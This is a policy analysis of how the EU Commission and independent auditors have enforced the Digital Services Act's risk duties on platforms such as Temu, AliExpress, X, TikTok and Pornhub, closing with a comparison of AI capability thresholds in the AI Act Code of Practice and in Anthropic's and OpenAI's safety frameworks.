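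To check Temu's estimate, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested. No first-round auditor is known to have tested the substance of a risk judgement in this way.

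In its announcement, the Commission gave no failure rates and did not explain how the testers chose the products. If they picked the most suspicious chargers, the results would overstate the problem across the site. Customs data can have the same bias, since officers tend to inspect parcels that look suspicious.

Even so, refuting a gross underestimate takes little evidence. Suppose a marketplace claims that at most 5% of its chargers are unsafe, and a tester buys 20 at random. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.3%. A small error is much harder to prove. If the true rate were 8%, the tester would need roughly 380 chargers for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the claim was too low. Someone would still have to decide whether a company that estimates 5% when the true rate is 8% has been "diligent".

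### AliExpress's single indicator

The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) is brief, but CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, republished the details in *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. The Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products, and had been unrealistic about its human moderators' workload. It had also failed to assess properly how its recommendations and advertising made the problem worse. In the Commission's own tests, the site recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before removing them.

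AliExpress had based its assessment on a single quantitative indicator, which did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form. The Commission's announcement does not name the indicator, but a hypothetical example shows how one figure can mislead. If a site has 1,000 illegal listings and its moderators detect 300 and remove 294, they have removed 98% of the listings they detected. But 706 illegal listings are still on sale, and the sellers of the 294 removed listings can post them again the next day.

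FTI had made much the same criticism of X's only indicator in 2024, with the same legal text and none of the Commission's powers.

The Commission also found that AliExpress had not taken effective measures to reduce the risk. Illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and shops kept trading after it had penalised them. Sellers evaded product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. They also got around the brand authorisation system, which was meant to stop counterfeits but had too few staff.

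*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework". The first-round auditors had mostly checked whether such a framework existed, while the Commission looked at what was for sale.

### What standard did the Commission apply?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said of Temu that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises". She said its assessment underestimated concrete risks and was unspecific, poorly evidenced and incomplete. Together, the two decisions make "diligently" much more definite. A company must have evidence about its own service, examine how the service's design spreads harm, and produce figures that measure whether its safeguards work. Its estimates must also be broadly consistent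 with what outsiders find by testing.

The Commission did not set a maximum share of illegal products or a minimum number of moderators. Its standard is enough to condemn a company that hardly measured anything, but it would not settle a dispute about a company that measured carefully and reached an optimistic conclusion.

The European Commission took a similar approach to mitigation in November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, a provisional view that Temu can contest. The Brussels Times reports the details in *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu had itself classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk, but did not prioritise them for physical checks. It asked sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often did not check the reports it received.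 It had not increased its inspections or human moderators in line with its listings, and sellers could commit many serious infringements before Temu suspended any of their stores.

Some of these findings require no threshold. If a company rates toys as high-risk and then doesn't check them first, its safeguards contradict its own assessment, and an auditor can see that by comparing two documents. The finding on suspensions does require one, because the Commission must believe that some smaller number of infringements would have been acceptable. To decide a borderline case, it would have to state that number.

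### Temu's action plan

After the fine, Temu had to propose how it would remedy the breach. The Commission accepted its plan on 26 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the five measures. Temu will:

- base its risk analysis on its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal content;
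- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods;
- examine how sellers might use its features to promote them.

Temu must also produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that Temu has four months to produce this assessment, while EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that the four months apply to the whole plan.

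The demand for metrics gives Temu's auditor more to check than the Act does. The auditor can recalculate a metric, check the data behind it, and compare it with the results of test purchases. If Temu's metric shows unsafe toys becoming rarer while the share of purchased toys that fail safety tests stays the same, the metric isn't reliable. But "reliable" is another undefined adjective. The plan, as reported, also lists no metrics and sets no target, so the auditor would still have to judge how much improvement is enough.

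Regulators can disagree about such plans. According to Jahangir, the European Board for Digital Services doubted whether some measures X proposed after its own fine were sufficient. The Commission accepted X's plan anyway, after X clarified it. That plan concerned transparency and researchers' access to data, where the duties are fairly specific.

### The Commission's findings beside the auditors' conclusions

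The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included gaps in its advertising database and in researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the risk duties. The table compares these cases and the two marketplace cases with auditors' first-round conclusions.

| Service and duty | Commission | First-round auditor |
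|---|---|---|
| AliExpress, assessing systemic risks (Article 34) | Breach, July 2026 | KPMG: no conclusion |
| AliExpress, mitigating them (Article 35) | Breach, July 2026 | KPMG: no conclusion |
| TikTok, assessing and mitigating the risks of addictive design (Articles 34 and 35) | Preliminary breach, February 2026 | KPMG: no conclusion |
| TikTok, advertising database (Article 39) | Preliminary breach, May 2025, then binding commitments | KPMG: no conclusion on some provisions |
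| X, advertising database (Article 39) | Breach, December 2025 | FTI: passed |
| X, researchers' access to public data (Article 40) | Breach, December 2025 | FTI: passed |
| Temu, assessing systemic risks (Article 34) | Breach, May 2026 | No first-round audit |
| Temu, mitigating them (Article 35) | Preliminary breach, November 2026 | No first-round audit |

AliExpress is the closest comparison, and its audit and the Commission's decision partly cover the same period. The first audits covered the period from late August 2023, when the duties took effect for the first 19 services. AliExpress sent the Commission its first risk assessment that month, and the Commission used it when opening proceedings in March 2024 (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). The July 2026 decision is based on the 2023 and 2024 assessments,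 so KPMG could have examined at least one of the two documents that the Commission later found inadequate.

The overlap is incomplete. The Commission found that the breaches lasted until at least June 2025, long after KPMG's audit, and its announcement does not give dates for the tests or separate the faults of the first assessment from those of the second. The site KPMG audited in 2024 might therefore have differed somewhat from the one the Commission tested. But noticing that the assessment itself relied on one weak indicator required no tests.

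None of these cases involved an auditor approving a company's handling of systemic risk and the Commission then finding a breach. This is largely because auditors withheld conclusions on the duties the Commission was investigating, and its findings concerned those same duties. The 14 services whose auditors did approve their handling of systemic risk, including YouTube, are not in the table, so the decisions cannot show whether those approvals were right.

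They also do not show whether FTI was right to fail X on systemic risk, because the December 2025 fine did not cover Articles 34 and 35. In fining X, the Commission did contradict FTI on the two more specific duties in the table.

### Could an auditor have reached the same findings?

Auditors could have made many of the AliExpress findings with ordinary methods. An auditor can sample penalised sellers and look up whether their shops kept trading. An auditor can also compare the number of moderators with the number of listings, using two figures from the company. Someone who knows the product categories can check a sample of listings for miscategorised products. Accountants perform similar checks on invoices and payments, and the Act already entitles auditors to the data.

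KPMG could also have obtained the more expensive evidence by hiring a laboratory as a subcontractor to test toys. Whether the company would have paid for that, or hired KPMG again afterwards, is a question about audit design. Consumer groups had also raised concerns. Jahangir notes that complaints from the European consumer organisation BEUC contributed to the proceedings against Temu, and that the Board's second annual report found that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments had missed. Such warnings can give an auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make testing compulsory.

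The Commission had advantages that no auditor has. It could use customs records, and it can fine companies that give it incorrect or misleading information. It also had more time, taking almost 19 months from opening the Temu case to the fine and 28 months for AliExpress, whereas FTI had about five months for its whole audit of X. Tech Policy Press' *EU Tests Limits of Platform Risk Assessments With €200 Million Temu Fine* points out that the fine closed only one of four lines of investigation. Much of the Commission's time presumably went on the companies' right to reply and on negotiation, not on gathering evidence, so the gap in working time is probably smaller than the gap in elapsed time.

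More importantly, the Commission has authority that auditors lack. X could disregard FTI's criticism of its metrics, but when the Commission criticised Temu's assessment, Temu had to submit a plan or face further penalties. The Commission's reading of "diligently" stands unless a court overturns it, so its decisions partly create the standard rather than just applying one that auditors had overlooked. The Commission even counted the Act's newness in AliExpress's favour when it set the company's fine, which suggests that the law had not been perfectly clear from the start.

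This is a fair defence of auditors who hesitated to say exactly what diligence requires, but it is a much weaker defence of an auditor who says nothing about a risk assessment that rests on one unsuitable figure. KPMG could have described that flaw in its report on AliExpress and left the Commission to judge compliance.

The Commission has not always relied on the yearly audit. In June 2025 it settled several other parts of the AliExpress case, including those on advertising transparency and tracing sellers, by making the company's promises binding. AliExpress agreed to report regularly to an independent monitoring trustee, who reports to the Commission each year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

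### Harms that are harder to count

Both decisions on systemic risk concern illegal goods, the easiest of the Act's harms to measure. Product safety law specifies how much of a chemical a toy may contain, so a laboratory can test which toys are illegal, and the Commission can compare the results with the company's estimate. But no law specifies how much a recommender system may distort an election debate. Even with a perfect record of what every user saw, people would disagree about how much of it was harmful and how much of the harm the platform had caused. The Temu and AliExpress decisions are therefore little evidence that the Commission could enforce the same duties for civic discourse.

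The TikTok case comes closer, because compulsive use of an app isn't illegal and no laboratory can test for it. The Commission's preliminary findings concern features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok's own teams had expected little from its screen-time tools, and the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss to be effective.

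The Commission faulted TikTok for ignoring relevant data and did not have to state how much night-time use is too much. An auditor could apply the same test to elections by asking what the company had measured and whether it had left out obvious evidence. The test works less well for mitigation. The Commission suggested changes to the app's basic design, but TikTok can reasonably ask how large a fall in compulsive use would satisfy the law.

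The findings are also weaker evidence than a final decision. In July 2026, Jahangir counted three fines under the Act, on X, Temu and AliExpress. The Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors by February 2026, so the case does not test the original wording as cleanly as the two marketplace cases do.

### Challenges in court

The EU's courts can still reject the Commission's readings. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each appealed the X fine to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. A critic of the fine quoted in Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) argued that the case is about due process and proportionality as well as transparency, and that its outcome will affect enforcement of the whole Act. A ruling on procedure could weaken other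 decisions. But the X fine does not involve the risk duties, so the court can decide the case without interpreting "diligently" or "effective".

A challenge to one of the other fines would be more informative. AliExpress said it would appeal, according to DW. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission imposes €200m penalty on Temu under DSA*, Temu said it was considering all its options, and that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Both companies called their fines disproportionate. If they argued only that in court, the judges could reduce the fines without deciding how much evidence a diligent company has to gather.

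## Did audits improve once the duties were spelled out?

Auditors gave companies better verdicts in the second round, but that round came too early to test whether clearer duties lead to better audits. The Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors, the most detailed explanation of any open-ended duty in the Act, on 14 July 2025. By then, the second audit periods for Google's services and X had ended, on 31 May and 30 June. The third round, whose reports companies began publishing in late 2026, is the first in which auditors could use the guidelines for most of the year under audit.

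### Better verdicts in the second round

Twenty-three services published second-round reports at the end of 2025. Temu and the pornography site XNXX were also due to publish one but had not done so by December. KPMG counts 79% of the conclusions on individual duties as positive, 15% as positive with comments and 6% as negative. A year earlier the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%.

The overall opinions barely changed, because one negative conclusion still makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025) objected to this rule in its reply to the auditors, who had found it compliant with 94% of the audited duties but still had to give each of its services a negative opinion. Nineteen services got a negative opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, got the first plain "positive", and Snapchat got "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission had so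 many investigations open.

The reports also became somewhat easier to use. Most auditors now include a table with their conclusion on each duty, which few did in the first round. But KPMG found that auditors still disclosed their testing methods inconsistently.

### What else could raise the share of positive conclusions

Companies fixed some faults. KPMG reports that negative conclusions on the public advertising databases fell from roughly 63% to 19%. Several platforms also stopped showing minors any ads, which makes it much easier to obey the ban on showing them profiled ads. These changes benefit users, but they would improve audit results even if auditors worked exactly as before.

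The group of services also changed. Four of the 23, including Stripchat and Pornhub, had their first audit in 2025. If all four had received only positive conclusions, and every service counts equally, the other 19 would average (23 × 79 − 4 × 100) / 19, or about 75%, which is still above the previous year's 72%. The newcomers can therefore explain at most about four of the seven points, and probably much less, since Pornhub did receive negative conclusions. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation after its user numbers fell, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat*, so the service with the cleanest report should disappear from later comparisons.

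Missing conclusions could matter more. KPMG's percentages again add up to 100, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. At the first-round rates, 100 conclusions would include 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If nothing changed at the companies but auditors withheld five of the negative conclusions the next year, the negative share of the remaining 95 would fall to 6.3% and the positive share would rise to 75.8%. That would reproduce the whole fall in negative conclusions and about half the rise in positive ones. Auditors also withheld conclusions in the first round, so only additional gaps would have this effect. X is one known case, where the new auditor gave no conclusion on two risk duties for which FTI had given negative ones.

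Wikipedia's result shows how easily such counts can mislead. It had no negative conclusions in the first round but the highest share of any service in the second, with the same auditor. That auditor gave one verdict for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied the verdict to every duty within the article, so a single fault could count several times.

The results for recommender systems are the best reason for caution. In the first round, 13% to 25% of conclusions on Articles 27 and 38 were negative, depending on the provision. In the second round, none were. Yet the Amsterdam court had ruled that Meta was breaching both articles in October 2025, shortly before the second-round reports came out. Meta's auditor must have either passed the two services on these duties or reached no conclusion.

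Some verdicts became harsher without any new guidance. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported, and from zero to 23% on the duty to give priority to trusted flaggers. Auditors may have become stricter, or they may have had more cases to sample. Both duties produce dated records, the kind of evidence that accounting firms had handled best in the first round.

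### What the guidelines on minors specify

Article 28(1) requires only "appropriate and proportionate measures" that keep minors safe and protect their privacy to a high standard. The guidelines make parts of this duty concrete enough for an auditor to check. The table draws on Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines* and the European Commission's text.

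| Question | Article 28(1) | The guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Which platforms must act? | Those "accessible to minors" | Possibly also those whose terms bar minors, if minors use them anyway |
| How should a company find the risks? | Not specified | Through a review that rates the risk to minors as low, medium or high |
| How should it check age? | Not specified | With reliable, non-intrusive tools; asking users their age is not enough on its own |
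| What should the default settings be? | Not specified | More private accounts, with location tracking and access to the microphone, photos and camera switched off |
| What about AI features? | Not specified | Off by default, with nothing that entices minors to use them |

The default settings come close to a precise duty. An auditor can open an account as a 14-year-old and see whether the app has access to the camera. Age checks remain harder to judge, because "reliable" does not specify how many children a tool may mistake for adults.

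The guidelines are not binding, but Compact suggests that companies could use them as benchmarks on a "comply or explain" basis, with auditors challenging the explanations. The guidelines should also affect how much auditors test, since Commission guidance can give an auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make testing compulsory.

*Private by Default, Protected by Design?* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, compares Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok against the guidelines. ÖIAT had no contract with the platforms and no right to their internal data, so at least some of the guidelines must be specific enough for an outsider to apply.

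### Auditors' treatment of Article 28(1) before the guidelines

KPMG's second-round percentages for Article 28(1) work out to 11 positive conclusions among 21 platforms, five positive with comments, two negative and three missing. The negative share stayed the same as the year before, while "positive with comments" rose from 11% to 24%. Auditors had no consistent approach to testing in either year. They recommended better age checks mainly to pornography sites and marketplaces. They gave no conclusion for several social media platforms because the Commission was investigating.

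Auditors were therefore already commenting more on child safety before they could use the guidelines as a benchmark. If they comment even more in the third round, the guidelines may not account for all of the increase.

The two platforms with the best second-round opinions soon faced questions from the Commission about protecting minors. On 26 March 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos had failed to protect minors and had not assessed the risks to them thoroughly enough (Bellissens, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*, 2026). It evaluated the sites against the guidelines (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, 2026). Stripchat's auditor had given no negative conclusions, so it had either passed the site on these duties or not judged them.

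On the same day, the Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat, which it suspects of exposing minors to grooming, recruitment for crime, and information about where to buy drugs and vapes (European Commission's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026)). Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the preliminary findings against Stripchat are not final. Still, an almost spotless audit was evidently a poor guide to whether the regulator would be satisfied.

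### The first reports since the guidelines

By 1 December 2026, companies had published only some of the third-round documents. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that most companies now compare their child protection with the guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Meta describes the guidelines as "fully integrated" in its risk assessment for Facebook and Instagram. Snapchat added two risks to its list: children under 13 getting onto the app, and criminals recruiting minors.

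Shared public guidelines are a better criterion than a manual that only the company and its auditor have read, because readers can use them to compare platforms and dispute a company's claims. But "fully integrated" is Meta's judgement of its own work. ÖIAT notes that in 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off its services. If an auditor only matched Meta's policies to the headings of the guidelines, the audit would be as procedural as those of 2024, despite the better criterion.

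Enforcement may also explain Snapchat's additions, since the Commission's investigation covers recruitment for crime. In July 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's settings expose minors' accounts too widely (MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026)). It cited the guidelines in asking TikTok to show minors' posts by default only to users the minor has accepted, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. An auditor could check that setting in a few minutes.

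### Pornhub's two negative verdicts

In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. It argued that checks would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir report.

Pornhub's argument deserves an answer, because Article 28(1) requires measures to be proportionate and a check that sends teenagers to worse sites might do more harm than good. But the argument depends on facts Pornhub could help establish, such as where its visitors go when a country requires age checks. Before the July 2025 guidelines, FTI had to defend its own view that asking users their age was inadequate. Now it can cite the Commission's view, and Pornhub has to explain why it should be an exception.

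FTI's verdict itself probably owes less to the guidelines than to FTI. The firm's earlier audit of X and the audit by X's next auditor, BDO, allow a rough comparison:

| Audit report | Auditor | Could the auditor use the guidelines? | Conclusion on protecting minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2024 | FTI | No | Negative |
| X, 2025 | BDO | Not during the audit period | Positive |
| Pornhub, 2025 | FTI | Late in the audit, if at all | Negative |
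| Pornhub, 2026 | FTI | Yes | Negative |

X's audit conclusion went from negative to positive after it changed auditors, though the law stayed the same. Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, and its conclusion remained negative after the Commission issued guidelines clarifying the law. Four audits of two very different companies can't settle the question, and the Commission had already reached a negative view of Pornhub by the time of FTI's second conclusion. But the guidelines were clearly not necessary for a negative conclusion, since FTI had reached one without them.

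The guidelines may have changed FTI's criteria or tests without changing its verdict. But the finding on Pornhub required almost no testing, because the company openly declines to check ages across the site. A platform that does check ages would be a much better test of the guidelines, because the auditor would have to measure how many children get through and decide whether that number is acceptable.

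Pornhub's decision to keep FTI also weakens the idea that a critical auditor always loses the client. The first negative verdict may have done Pornhub little harm, because the Commission had already opened proceedings against it in May 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*). Those proceedings covered the protection of minors. FTI still reached a conclusion in 2026 while they were pending, whereas the auditors of several social media platforms under investigation did not.

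Pornhub still refused in 2026, despite the Commission's guidelines and the two verdicts. In 2024, X had put off FTI's recommendation on age checks by saying it would wait for those guidelines, but Pornhub no longer had that excuse because they had already been published.

### Risk duties without comparable guidance

The Commission has published no equivalent guidelines on assessing systemic risk in general. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) lists risks and possible measures, including some for search engines, but an auditor cannot tell from a list of measures when a company has done enough.

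Auditors remained hesitant in their conclusions on these duties in the second round. KPMG's percentages for Article 35(1), the duty to mitigate risks, correspond to seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four missing. KPMG links the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to "broad and subjective interpretation" and again calls for more guidance. Auditors again mainly asked for better records of how companies assess new features, and of why and when they adopt each safeguard.

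The two negative conclusions are new, however. Only X had failed this duty in the first round, and BDO reached no conclusion on X's compliance with it in the second, so both must concern other services. Another auditor gave a negative conclusion under Article 25(1), which forbids manipulative design, because of a platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers. That duty is open-ended, and the auditor applied it before the Commission published its preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll. So a few auditors were becoming bolder even without guidelines on systemic risk.

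The companies' own risk assessments improved less. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reviews what Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube published for 2023 to 2025. ECNL concludes that the assessments are unlikely to give outsiders meaningful insight into how the platforms reduce risks. It asks companies to:

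- assess specific risks instead of making vague declarations;
- examine harm to fundamental rights as diligently as other risks;
- publish the information behind their claims;
- explain what outside groups told them and what they changed as a result;
- account more consistently for the EU's different languages and countries.

The fourth request concerns the same gap EY left at YouTube in 2024, when it accepted attendance records as evidence of consultation. ECNL campaigns for civil society groups, so it has an interest in platforms listening to them. It also reviewed risk assessments rather than audits. But auditors had examined the earlier assessments and recommended changes, and after three years outsiders still could not tell whether the safeguards worked.

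The 2026 assessments have similar weaknesses. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir note that this may not cover all the synthetic videos on the platform, so the figure cannot show how many TikTok missed. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as content made elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating whether X's own Grok chatbot had generated such images.

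Assessments of child protection improved after the Commission issued guidelines, while assessments of other risks stagnated. Guidelines alone evidently don't explain the difference. The Commission has also issued guidelines on reducing risks to electoral processes, as the EU law journal eucrim notes. Yet *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compares the first two sets of risk reports and finds no "substantive evolution" in how platforms handle risks to elections and civic discourse. The guidelines on minors may be working better because they name individual settings, or because the Commission has used them against several companies.

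Later rounds will not provide a clean comparison either, because there is now some guidance on the general risk duties. The Temu and AliExpress decisions of 2026 gave "diligently" a more definite meaning. They came too late to shape most of the third-round audits but should influence the fourth round.

### The Commission's review of the Act

On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence for its evaluation of the whole Act, which it aims to finish by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several provisions that the evaluation will examine, such as those on reporting illegal content, handling complaints, settling disputes out of court and codes of conduct. The list does not mention the yearly audits or the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But it begins with the word "including", so the Commission could still cover them,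 and anyone can raise them in a submission until 22 January 2027. If the Commission waits for the evaluation before changing the audit rules, companies will have completed most or all of a fourth round of audits under the current rules.

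## Are capability thresholds for frontier models definite enough to audit against?

A capability threshold specifies a dangerous ability, so an auditor knows what to look for. But developers mostly leave open how to test for the ability and how good at it a model must be to cross the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer typically needs safeguards that are "adequate" or that rest on a "strong argument", and these standards are also open-ended. An auditor would have to judge both whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough.

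### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024), the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act calls them models "with systemic risk", which here means the risk of large-scale harm from what a model can do, not the harms listed in the DSA. Because a developer can hardly tell from that definition whether its model qualifies, the article also presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic.

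An auditor can check this figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. But the figure measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the model is, and it only determines which models the duties apply to. A developer can also argue that its model is an exception.

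Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to test the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It does not specify how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to act. If anything, the duty to assess and mitigate is vaguer than the duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which at least list harms to look for and measures to consider.

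The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
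- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

For each of these, the signatory must set measurable risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory also needs acceptance criteria, which explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

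An auditor can check more under the Code than under the DSA, because a developer fails if it has no tiers or cannot explain how it measures them. But the Code lets developers set the tiers themselves. If a developer sets its limit very high, the auditor can object only by arguing that the tier is not "appropriate". EY was in much the same position with the manual in which Google defined "diligently". A measurable tier for manipulation may be as hard to write as a figure for damage to civic discourse.

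### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its current thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in force since July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each type of risk.

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
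| New weapons | The model can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| AI research | The model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

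The two companies describe similar dangers but set different thresholds. For help with known weapons, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic names none. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is the best AI models of 2023. If AI tripled the pace of research at both companies, Anthropic would be over its threshold, but OpenAI would not meet the speed criterion for its "Critical" level. An auditor who applied each company's own standard could correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same ability, as DSA auditors did when platforms wrote their own definitions of "easily accessible".

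A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, rewording the threshold for AI research in two of them and the threshold for new weapons in another. It publishes each change with its reasons, and some changes made the wording clearer. Still, the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a frontier lab will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. An auditor could limit this problem by settling which version of the policy applies before the audit starts, much as platforms must hand over their benchmarks in advance.

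### A biological weapons threshold beside Article 34

The table below divides Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks into six parts each, with the DSA's safeguards taken from Article 35.

| Part | Anthropic's threshold | Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or harm | Fairly definite: helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons | Broad: four groups of harm, some as wide as "civic discourse" |
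| Measure | Open: no unit for the amount of help | Open: severity and probability, with no unit |
| Method | Open: Anthropic chooses the tests | Mostly open: the company must consider listed factors, such as recommender systems |
| Pass mark | Open: "significantly" | Open: "diligently" |
| Required safeguard | Partly definite: at least the current level of protection, plus a "strong argument" that it is enough | Open: "reasonable, proportionate and effective" |
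| Consequence of failing | Weak: the policy is voluntary | Definite: the Commission can impose fines and demand changes |

Only the first row clearly favours the threshold. That advantage is valuable because an auditor who knows which ability to test can design a test for it. The usual design is an uplift study, in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers cannot ask participants to make a real weapon, so they use stand-ins such as harmless organisms, written plans or single laboratory steps.

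Suppose 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. An auditor would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would then have a measure and a method, but Anthropic's policy contains no figure to compare the result with. One expert could call 15 percentage points a significant increase. Another might reply that the stand-in was the easiest part of the process, and that the novices would have failed at a later step.

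Anthropic initially tried to settle more of this in advance. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the threshold. That accurately reflects an immature science, in which a fixed test could easily become outdated within months. But it means an auditor would have to judge the quality of an argument, as with Article 34, though on a much narrower subject.

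### Safeguards that are good enough

Whether a model has crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons now matters somewhat less, because Anthropic already applies protections it calls ASL-3 and plans to keep or improve them. They include classifiers (automated filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the filters. Anthropic first introduced these protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold.

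An auditor can confirm that each protection exists. Whether they are enough depends on Anthropic's recommendation to the whole industry, which calls for developers to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The recommendation sets no maximum rate of successful jailbreaks and no minimum number of hours that a filter must withstand a skilled attacker. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, noting that one developer's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

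The early versions of the policy were more definite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally tied each capability level to required safeguards, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and said it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It had also found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

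Both reasons are sensible, but the change makes an audit less informative. When a policy has a fixed list of controls, an auditor can report that one is missing, and everyone can see that the company has broken a commitment. Under the current policy, an auditor might find Anthropic's safety argument weak without finding any such breach.

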